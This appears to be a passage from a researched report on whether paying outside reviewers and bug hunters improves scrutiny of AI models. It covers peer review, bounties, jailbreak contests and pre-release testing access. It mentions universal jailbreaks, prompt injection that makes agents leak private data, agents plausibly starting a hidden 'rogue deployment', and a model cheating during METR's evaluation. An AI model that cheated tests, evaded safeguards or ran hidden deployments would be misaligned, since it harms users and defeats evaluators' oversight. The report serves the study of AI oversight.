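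Who pays may matter more. In the game, authors also returned less when the reviewer's earnings matched theirs, and these reviewers were again too generous with positive ratings. A similar worry led to a dispute at the journal Scientific Reports when it announced that authors could pay a private company for faster review. Akst reported in *Fast-Track Peer Review Controversy* that the biogeographer Mark Maslin resigned as one of the journal's editors, objecting that this would create a two-tier system.

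Times Higher Education recalled that scholars had protested about similar schemes in 2011. One of them, the psychologist Alex Holcombe, feared "reciprocity bias", the natural tendency to return favours. Critical Care Medicine and Biology Open avoided the most obvious form of this bias because the journals paid the reviewers. A developer that pays its own testers is closer to an author who pays for a review.

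### Reviewer shortages and AI-written reviews

Reviewers who are short of time can refuse invitations or ignore them. *The political economy of academic publishing* reports a survey of Austrian social scientists, who received an average of 16.7 review requests each in 2019 and wrote about 7.5 reviews, at roughly seven hours each. Accepting every request would have taken about three working weeks. At Biology Open, 39% of people invited under the conventional system never replied.

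Authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, where new reviewers start from the beginning. Aczel and colleagues suggest that journals share more of their reviews, which they estimate could save about 28 million hours a year. But this would also remove some useful repetition, since the second NeurIPS committee sometimes found a mistake that the first had missed. AI evaluators who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to share anything.

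Machine-learning conferences have grown especially fast. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS had risen more than fivefold since the 2014 experiment. The conference received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and needed about 27,000 reviews, since nearly every paper got at least three. The organisers found no sign that decisions had become more arbitrary as the conference grew. But that finding predates chatbots that can write a convincing review in seconds, which let overworked volunteers easily meet their obligations without reading the paper.

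Many reviewers seem to have used AI to write reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-written. Detection software can make mistakes, so the figure is approximate. ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they submitted. The conference could reject reviewers' own papers if they broke these rules.

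That penalty shows how an organiser can hold volunteers to account without paying them. Many conference reviewers are also authors, so they have something to lose. Biology Open gets a similar effect by refusing to pay for a poor review. An AI developer has less hold over an unpaid doctor who tests its chatbot. It can only end the doctor's access or not invite them again, and it could do either to an honest critic too.

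An AI-written review may still be good. Human reviewers caught fewer than three of the nine major errors in the BMJ papers on average, which is a low standard to beat. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews by GPT-5 Pro with those of paid experts at The Unjournal, which evaluates papers in economics and social science. The paper treats the experts' judgements as a useful but noisy standard rather than as the truth, and the NeurIPS results make it hard to justify treating them as anything stronger.

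The greater danger is that organisers may think they have several independent opinions when they don't. Three reviewers who miss different errors can find about twice as many as one would alone, but if all three submit the output of the same model, they may find hardly more than a single reviewer would. In AI oversight, a volunteer might also use a developer's chatbot to assess that developer's safety report, and any blind spots in the model could then appear in both the report and the review.

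### How far the results apply to AI reviewers

Peer reviewers have better access than most outside reviewers of AI, because they receive the complete manuscript. The BMJ reviewers could have found every planted error by reading carefully, but on average they missed most of them. Someone who tests an AI model through an account sees only its answers to the questions they think to ask, and the developer may have left out information that would have revealed a problem.

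The BMJ results apply most directly to methodology reviews, such as the one OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, because those reviewers also judge a written account of someone else's experiments. The results are less relevant to red-teaming, because a red-teamer can try an attack and see whether it works, and a successful attack is hard to dispute. Red-teamers may also spend more time than reviewers. The GPT-4 testers each worked 10 to 40 hours, while Aczel and colleagues assumed that a review takes six.

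Peer reviewers also don't depend on the author for access. An editor chooses them and sends them the manuscript, and authors often never learn who they were. The editor can keep sending papers to a reviewer who recommends rejection. AI developers choose most of their own testers, know their names and decide who gets early access to the next model. One of the more reassuring BMJ results is that signing a report did not change how many errors reviewers found. Applying that result to AI is risky, because authors had no way to stop those reviewers from receiving future manuscripts.

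Peer reviewers can also help to stop a paper. They only make recommendations, but NeurIPS rejected about three-quarters of its submissions in 2021, so authors who want to be accepted have good reason to answer criticism. This power is limited because authors can submit elsewhere, and more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues. But an outside AI reviewer usually has no power to reject. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim about risk, but it could not reject the report and hold up a model until Anthropic had corrected the claim.

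These differences mostly suggest that unpaid AI reviewers will be less effective than unpaid peer reviewers. The difference in motivation could point either way. Bravo and colleagues think that academics review conscientiously partly because they expect others to do the same for them. A biologist who tests a chatbot has no such expectation of the developer, so payment may do less to reduce their goodwill. But a biologist who volunteers because they are worried about AI risk might be uncomfortable taking the company's money. Experts don't seem to be put off merely because a company profits from their work, since the Austrian researchers did about six in seven of their reviews for commercial publishers.

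Biology Open's contracts may be the most useful idea for AI, where testing before release often starts at short notice. A public institute could sign up a pool of experts in advance, agree a fee and a deadline, and call on those who were free when a model needed testing. The journal's results suggest more of them would accept and finish on time.

Trials of paying reviewers don't suggest that paid experts would notice more. To find out, researchers would need to combine the BMJ's method of planting errors with Critical Care Medicine's method of offering some reviewers a fee. They could plant errors in a developer's safety report, send it to a few hundred qualified people, and offer a fee to half of them at random. Paying 200 reviewers $250 each would cost $50,000, less than Biology Open spent on its pilot.

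## What do bug bounties show about paying only for results?

A bug bounty pays only for flaws that qualify, whereas journals that pay reviewers usually pay for a completed review even if the reviewer finds no errors. AI developers borrowed bounties from software companies, whose programs have produced years of data on how people respond when their pay depends on results.

### From search to reward

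The company first publishes the scope of the bounty, which lists the products covered and the types of flaw it will pay for. It usually adds a table of maximum rewards. Bug hunters then choose a programme and search in their own time, without a contract.

A hunter who finds a flaw sends in a report explaining it and how to reproduce it. Staff at the company, or at a platform such as HackerOne, then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real and within scope, and how much damage it could do. Many reports fail at this stage. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) note that most reports to Google, which runs some of the world's largest bounty programmes, never lead to a bug for a product team to fix.

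Sridhar and Ng (2021) explain in *Hacking for good* that the company pays only the first person to report a flaw. Other hunters can keep finding the same flaw until the company fixes it, which took a median of 52 days in the programmes studied. Someone who finds it on day 40 may have worked as hard as the first person but earns nothing.

If the report passes these checks, the company decides how much to pay. Google's reviewers can pay less than the listed maximum if an attack has limitations, or add a bonus for a good report.

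Paying only for results moves the risk of wasted time from the company to the hunter. Suppose a consultant charges $100 an hour and finds two flaws in 100 hours. The company pays $10,000, and would pay the same if the consultant found nothing. Hunters on HackerOne earned a median of $800 per bounty, according to Sridhar and Ng. At that rate, a hunter who found the same two flaws in 100 hours would cost the company $1,600 and earn $16 an hour. If one of the flaws was a duplicate, the hunter would earn $8 an hour.

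A company that pays only for results still needs people to read the reports. Sridhar and Ng cite an estimate that the average public programme cost $85,000 a year and uncovered 156 flaws, or about $545 each. The estimate leaves out platform fees and the time staff spent sorting reports. Public programmes, which anyone can join, attract about 3.5 times as many hunters as invitation-only private ones, but roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

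Hunters often dispute companies' assessments of their reports. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 hunters for *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, and 16 recalled such a disagreement. Five thought companies might trick hunters to avoid paying. The bounty platform can mediate but generally can't overrule the company, and four hunters thought platforms favoured companies because companies are their customers. A hunter who feels cheated can move to another programme, but has already done the work.

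### Do bigger rewards bring in more flaws?

Economists answer this kind of question with the price elasticity of supply, which compares the change in what people supply with the change in what they get for it:

**Elasticity = percentage change in valid reports ÷ percentage change in reward**

An elasticity of 1 means reports rise in proportion to rewards, and 0 means hunters send in the same number whatever the company pays.

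Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how the number of valid reports bug hunters submit each month varies with the size of the bounties. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which gave them more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes that had received over 50,000 valid reports between them. Their estimate allowed for differences such as the programme's age and how quickly the company fixed flaws.

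In Sridhar and Ng's main models, a 1% increase in the bounty was associated with about 0.007 to 0.008 more valid reports a month. The median programme received four a month, so this is an increase of just under 0.2%. They put the elasticity at between 0.1 and 0.2.

If the elasticity is constant and between 0.1 and 0.2, a company that doubles its reward can expect 7% to 15% more valid reports (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07; 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For the median programme, that is one extra report every two to four months. The company's bill would more than double, because it would pay the higher price for every report, including those it would have received anyway.

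Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money, so companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. This conclusion suits HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes and employed Ng. Their estimate of the effect of higher rewards is also probably too low, as they acknowledge, because they had no data on how severe the flaws were. If a higher reward leads a hunter to report one serious flaw instead of two trivial ones, this appears in their model as a fall in output. Companies may also raise rewards when reports are falling, which would make the increase look less effective than it was. Sridhar and Ng corrected for reverse causation in some of their other variables, but not in the size of the bounty.

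Google provided a cleaner test in July 2024, when it made the first substantial change since 2013 to the rewards in its main programme. It raised the maximum reward for flaws in Tier 0, the parts of its systems where an attack could have global impact, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after. Their data cover 957 flaws found by 487 people.

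| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average pay | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 |
| High-merit reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 |
| Tier 0 | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About +125% | 7.24 |

The monthly counts and the change in pay for Tier 0 are calculated from other figures in the paper.

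The elasticity for all flaws together is close to Sridhar and Ng's. Google's monthly spending on rewards nearly quadrupled, from about $53,000 to about $202,000, while the number of flaws rose by 37%. The 13 extra flaws a month therefore cost about $11,500 each.

This price looks less extravagant given the types of flaw found. Hunters went from finding about one Tier 0 flaw every three months to finding more than three a month. The number of high-merit reports, which Google's reviewers considered exceptionally good, tripled. Tier 2 flaws fell from about 29% of the total to about 14%, which suggests that some hunters switched from less important targets to more important ones.

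Severity, meaning how bad an attack was, changed less than tier, meaning what the hunter attacked. The number of high-severity flaws rose by only 55%, although average pay for them more than tripled, and the overall mix of severities showed no statistically significant change. Google's money seems to have bought better reports and attention to its most important systems, rather than a general shift towards more damaging attacks.

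The evidence that higher rewards caused these changes is strongest for Tier 0, where the number of flaws jumped around the time rewards rose. Two Google programmes that kept the same reward tables showed no similar jump. But there were only about six Tier 0 flaws before rewards rose and 20 after, so the elasticity of 7.24 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32.4). The evidence for an effect on the total number of flaws is weaker, because the overall increase disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme in October 2024. The rise in high-value flaws remained. Google may also have attracted some hunters from other companies, which would then have received less scrutiny.

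### Why hunters rank money first

Akgul and colleagues asked 159 hunters to rate the benefits of bounty work, and money came first. They converted the ratings into scores that estimate how often a hunter would put one benefit above another. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would put money above learning about 53% of the time (0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.170)). A hunter would put money above altruism about 75% of the time and above reputation about 80%.

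Elasticity measures how people respond to a change in pay, not how much they care about being paid, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Sridhar and Ng's view that hunters care mostly about things other than pay. A hunter who needs the money may already search every free evening, and doubling the reward wouldn't give them more time or more flaws to find. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, probably because earlier hunters had already found the easy flaws.

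Hunters care about their chance of getting a reward as well as its size. When choosing a programme, those in the survey gave the most weight to its scope, ahead of the reward, since a wider scope gives them more places to look for bugs. A 50% chance of $200 is worth the same on average as a 10% chance of $1,000, but it is much better for someone who needs to earn something this month.

Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on two kinds of hunter. Incidental hunters come across flaws while using a product or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward won't help them find more flaws. Professional hunters treat bounties as a major source of income, so they can spend months on a difficult target if it pays well enough. After Google raised its rewards, the number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small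 group of them was unusually productive. Existing hunters also found more of the high-value flaws, so there is no sign here that money crowded out their other motives.

This account fits both sets of results, although Google's data contain nothing about hunters' motives or other jobs. The interviews also suggest that motives vary, since eight of the 24 hunters said something mattered more to them than money. A developer can therefore probably pay modest rewards if it only wants ordinary users to report problems, but it will have to pay much more if it wants experts to spend weeks on its best-protected systems.

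### Who hunts and what they earn

A small group does much of the successful work. Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7% of hackers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports, about nine times as many per person as everyone else. At Google, the vast majority of newcomers never found a bug that counted.

Earnings are similarly uneven. Of the 115 hunters who reported their yearly bounty income in the survey by Akgul and colleagues, 33 earned less than $1,000, another 57 earned less than about $30,000, and only 12 earned $75,000 or more. Most of the hunters surveyed worked on bounties for less than ten hours a week. At eight hours a week for 50 weeks, $1,000 a year works out to $2.50 an hour and $30,000 to $75 an hour. The survey doesn't show how many hunters were at either extreme, because Akgul and colleagues published incomes and hours separately. They also recruited mainly from people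 who had published successful reports, so the survey probably missed many who earned nothing and gave up.

One large payment can make a bounty programme look more generous than it is. Soon after OpenAI opened its first bounty, which advertised rewards of up to $20,000, Fortune (2023) reported that the company had paid for 14 flaws at an average of $1,287.50. Most payments were between $200 and $300, but one was $6,500, more than a third of the total if the average covered all 14.

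Most hunters can't rely on this income. One told Akgul and colleagues about "days or even weeks where I don't find any single bug". Four interviewees kept a full-time job for financial stability, and five said the uncertainty stopped them from hunting full-time. According to HackerOne's figures, cited by Sridhar and Ng, most of its hunters work part-time and 27% are full-time students.

Bounties do reach people whom developers might not invite, and a bounty hunter doesn't have to know anyone at the company. Of the roughly 150 survey respondents who said where they lived, 64 were in South Asia, 23 in Europe and 22 in North America. Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. That is a much wider geographic spread than the GPT-4 red team had.

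But open entry has not brought in many women. The survey included 147 men, two women and two people who described their gender in another way. About four in five respondents were under 30. A bounty for harmful chatbot behaviour that attracted the same people could find many technical faults but miss problems that mainly affect women or older users.

### What AI developers have paid

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually full figures for two contests to break the safeguards on Claude models. Entrants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions.

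Anthropic ran the first contest privately over two months. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic doesn't mention any payments for partial success. If it made none, the participants earned nothing. Even if one of them had won the full $15,000, average pay would have been only about $5 an hour.

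The public contest in February 2025 lasted a week. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work, and paid $55,000 to four entrants, one of them a team of two. That averages about $15 an hour, but nearly 99% of entrants got nothing. At the $100 an hour that many GPT-4 testers earned, the same work would have cost $370,000.

The average would have been lower, about $8 an hour, if Anthropic had paid only the prizes it announced: $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It voluntarily paid another $25,000 to two entrants who had also passed every level.

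Anthropic's count of participants may also leave out people who failed the first level, because a chart caption gives 339 as the number who passed it. If their hours are missing too, the true rate was below $15. Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until two days after the contest opened, so some people evidently took part for reasons other than money.

Triage was difficult even with a fixed list of questions. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the answers, and the model refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Most of the affected entrants ran the grader again. Anthropic later regraded the work of two people who had passed level seven but not level eight, because a grading error could have denied them a prize.

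OpenAI has several bounties with very different rewards. It opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026, covering AI abuse and safety risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. OpenAI's separate bounty for security flaws pays up to $100,000, which the company raised from $20,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

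To earn the $7,500, a hunter must report a severe problem that happens consistently and recommend clear steps for dealing with it. OpenAI has discretion over the amount. A hunter who can find both kinds of flaw could earn up to 13 times as much for a security flaw, and the Google results suggest that skilled hunters notice such differences.

OpenAI pays more for jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards on dangerous biology, but it restricts who can take part. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten test questions answered with a single jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success. Entrants had to be on a vetted list or apply,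 and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found.

In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme that also covers GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not announce how many people had taken part or what it had paid them. If 100 people each spent 20 hours and one won the full reward, average pay would be $25 an hour, up from $12.50 under the old terms.

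| Programme | Who could enter | Top reward offered | Known participation and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private contest | Invited participants | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours, no winner of the top reward |
| Anthropic, public contest, 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, $55,000 for four entrants |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | Anyone | $7,500 | Not stated in the announcement |
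| OpenAI biology bounty, since July 2026 | Approved applicants | $50,000 | Not stated in the announcement |

### Why curl stopped paying

A bounty can also attract more reports than anyone has time to check. This happened to curl, free software that other programs use to transfer data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project began a bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and just over $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 per vulnerability. He considered the programme a success for most of its life.

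The problem grew when people began using AI to write reports. A chatbot could produce a long, convincing account of a flaw that did not exist, and the person who submitted it risked almost nothing. The curl team had to read it carefully in case it was true. According to the website CoClaw, Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

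Stenberg tried several remedies before he gave up on rewards. According to LWN, a free software news site, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some offenders, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. The project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

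The bad reports then largely disappeared, but the number of reports went up. The project returned to HackerOne in March without rewards. By late April, it was getting reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate in earlier years (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Around 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, a share similar to or slightly higher than in 2024, before the flood. Almost all the reporters now used AI, and most of their reports were very good. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than half as many as the bounty had confirmed in nearly seven years.

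Many of the other reports were useful too. In a later post, Stenberg (2026) noted that about 43% of reports earlier in the year identified a bug that was not a security risk. With the confirmed vulnerabilities included, nearly three in five reports identified a real fault.

Ending the rewards probably discouraged people who were submitting invented flaws in the hope of being paid. But it can't explain the whole improvement, because AI tools were getting better at the same time. Stenberg polled other free software projects, and people from more than two dozen of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, but it suggests that much of the improvement would have happened even if curl had kept paying.

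Curl's experience supports Sridhar and Ng's view that people will look for flaws without much financial incentive, but it also suggests that unpaid scrutiny can burden the organisation that receives it. Checking good reports and fixing the flaws they describe also takes time, and Stenberg warned that the growing volume would worsen the overload on software maintainers. AI also makes the effective hourly rate harder to interpret, because one person with a capable model can now search many programs in an evening.

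### Which AI risks suit a bounty

Bounties work best for flaws that one person can demonstrate and the company can check quickly, such as an attack that makes an AI agent send a user's private data to a stranger. Once OpenAI's staff have repeated the attack, engineers can try to block it. OpenAI requires such an attack to succeed at least half the time. This rule excludes some real dangers, but it spares staff from chasing results they can't reproduce.

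Developers can offer bounties for some broader risks by setting a precise test. "Could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" is too vague for a bounty, so a developer can instead pay people who get the model to answer five specified questions. A successful entry shows that the safeguard failed, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help someone who lacked the skill or equipment to use them.

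OpenAI's rules also show where bounties stop being useful. BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty* explains that the company's original bounty excluded model safety problems because they were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. The 2026 safety programme accepts more, but OpenAI still looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps" when a flaw falls outside the listed categories. The programme still excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

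Roya Pakzad's finding that GPT-4 made up more information in Farsi than in English would be hard to reward under such rules. One invented name proves little, since the model makes mistakes in English too. Showing the difference requires comparing many answers in both languages, and fixing it may take months of extra training. Someone would have to do the whole comparison before knowing whether the company considered the difference large enough to qualify for payment.

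Slow harms are even harder for bounty hunters to find. If some people become more isolated after talking to a chatbot every evening for a year, each conversation may look fine on its own. Researchers would need to follow many users and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot. A bounty hunter can't do this in a few weekends, and the result may be a small change in the average rather than a fault that anyone can reproduce.

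Bounties also don't pay for negative findings, even though developers rely on such findings. None of the 183 people in Anthropic's private contest found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic cited their thousands of hours of work as a sign that its safeguards were robust. Their failure was useful evidence, but people who expect to earn nothing may stop early or try only the methods they already know, so an hour of unsuccessful hunting is weaker evidence than an hour of systematic testing. An entrant in the later public contest found a universal jailbreak, although the system and questions had changed.

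A reviewer who checks a developer's safety report faces a similar problem. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report was useful, but it did not concern a flaw that others could reproduce on a computer. Under a bounty, Anthropic would have had to decide whether criticism of its own reasoning deserved a reward. If METR had found the reasoning sound, it would have earned nothing for the same work. Reviewers who do this work need to be paid for their time, whether through an hourly fee, a salary or a retainer.

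## How deep does outside review of AI models go, and is money what limits it?

Paying reviewers lets them work longer, but it makes a review deeper only if money is what limits it. A biologist who spends a week questioning a chatbot may learn less about its dangers than a colleague who spends a day reading the developer's own test results.

### What makes a review deep

The simplest ways for readers to judge a review's depth are to check how many hours the reviewers worked and how many days they had access to the model. The version they saw also matters, because developers may keep changing a model until shortly before its release. Some reviewers see only the model's answers, while others can read its reasoning (the notes it writes while working on a problem) or the developer's internal documents. Reviewers who choose their own questions can investigate areas the developer didn't. Reviews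 also go out of date, and the AI Security Institute suggests testing again after significant changes, such as connecting a released model to web search.

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access also gives them a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each word it produced, and may let them train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them access to all the internal calculations.

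The level of access matters when a model fails a test on, say, growing a virus. An evaluator with black-box access, which is often all outsiders get, sees only the model's answer and may not know whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. An evaluator who can retrain the model to stop refusing has a better chance of finding out.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which draws on the same report, adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for later models, and that one tester called the change reckless.

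The hours spent on testing have probably fallen less than the calendar time. GPT-4's outside testers each put in only 10 to 40 hours over several months, whereas a full-time evaluator can work 120 hours in three weeks. But the GPT-4 testers had time to read papers or consult colleagues between sessions, which is difficult for a team with only a few days.

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect public statements about testing periods, then spot-checked the results. The list covers only models with a published testing period, so those models may not be typical.

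| Model | Outside tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
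| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The first two rows fit the Financial Times report. METR then got more time for o3 and GPT-5, but the later periods are shorter again. The table mixes developers and testers, so it can't establish an industry trend, but it shows no lasting return to longer tests. The figures can also overstate how much testing took place, because testers may not test for the whole access period. The US institute CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

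The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first version of the model four weeks before release, but shared preliminary results six days before release. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. They can still find obvious weaknesses with tests they already have.

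A longer testing period also has a disadvantage, because if testers start 20 business days before release, the developer may then change the model so much that the public gets something different from what they tested. For example, ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 and told readers that it had not had the final one. This is the oldest evaluation listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

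### Checking an experiment without running it

Outsiders can also examine a single experiment in depth without using the model themselves, as they did with gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI made the model as dangerous as it could by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and separately on hacking exercises. The retrained model still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "High" danger level. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

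METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and test transcripts. The transcripts and preliminary results came from another model, o4-mini, because OpenAI asked for comments before running the final version of the experiments on gpt-oss. METR therefore saw less of gpt-oss, but it could still influence the experiments.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's summary adds up to eight. The difference may come from a recommendation about danger thresholds that METR considered only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. OpenAI listed both the adopted and the rejected recommendations in the document it published with the model.

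Some of the changes were substantial. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten experts, so an error in it could have changed the overall verdict. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

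The limits OpenAI set make the high adoption rate for urgent recommendations less impressive. A recommendation had to be something the company could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a reviewer could not have recommended another six months of work. METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

Secrecy limited the review too. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for when a model had reached the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. METR could therefore judge how OpenAI measured the danger, but it could not have checked the result against those thresholds even with a larger budget.

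Money might have helped with the experiment itself, which needed infrastructure and expertise that OpenAI called "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". A wealthy funder could rent computers and hire engineers, although probably not in a few weeks. OpenAI could also have let outsiders run their own training tasks on its computers, which is a form of grey-box access, so outsiders lacked computing power partly because they lacked this access.

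Once OpenAI released gpt-oss, anyone with enough computing power could download the model and try to make it dangerous. Outsiders then needed money more than permission, but their findings could no longer stop the release.

### Working inside the company

Much of the recent debate is about how early outsiders can start testing and how much they can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is too late for some dangers. Its example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

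METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the broadest review so far. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation. METR says it could reach this conclusion without the caveats in its earlier work because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access.

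OpenAI has now invited outsiders to work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what the nonprofit research lab will see over six weeks from early December: a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; the models' full reasoning; selected tests and safety documents; and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce does not consider this access comparable to an employee's.

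Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI involves far more labour. Six people will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). That is about 4,000 hours of work, not far below the 5,000 hours that more than 400 people spent on GPT-5. If each earned $195,000 a year, the top salary for most UK AISI staff, their pay for the four months would total $390,000.

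Those hours may not allow a very deep review. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo's head of research, OpenAI treated the assignment as covering only one part of one model's training. Researchers at another group, Nightingale, thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. OpenAI said the pilot would include models, training records, monitoring information and staff support. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company considers Apollo's complaint a mischaracterisation.

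Apollo's complaint dates from early December, so OpenAI may still widen the access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers also think the programme falls far short.

### Would more money have helped?

The table compares the main cases. The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts.

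| Review | Time | What the reviewers could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, GPT-4 | Before its release in March 2023 | Early versions | No access to the final version |
| METR, GPT-5 | Three weeks in 2025 | Pre-release versions and the model's reasoning | Time |
| METR, gpt-oss | Several weeks in 2025 | Draft paper, training details and test transcripts | Computing power, secrecy and OpenAI's rules on scope |
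| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | Three working days in 2026 | A pre-release version | Time |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Period not stated, 2026 | Final version, full reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | Cheating by the model, and no direct access to internal systems |
| METR, four companies | February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Partial reliance on the companies' own statements |
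| Transluce, OpenAI pilot | Six weeks from December 2026 | Several models, their reasoning and selected documents | Access |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI pilot | Four months, six people | Disputed | Access, according to Apollo |

Money is often not what limits outside review, and the UK institute is the clearest evidence of this. It has a large budget and staff, but had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first version of the same model 12 days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

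Hiring more people only partly makes up for a short deadline. Twenty people working for three days put in as much work as three people working for 20 days. But if the smaller team discovers that a test was faulty, it can redesign the test and run it again the following week. The larger team may have to report the faulty result or leave it out.

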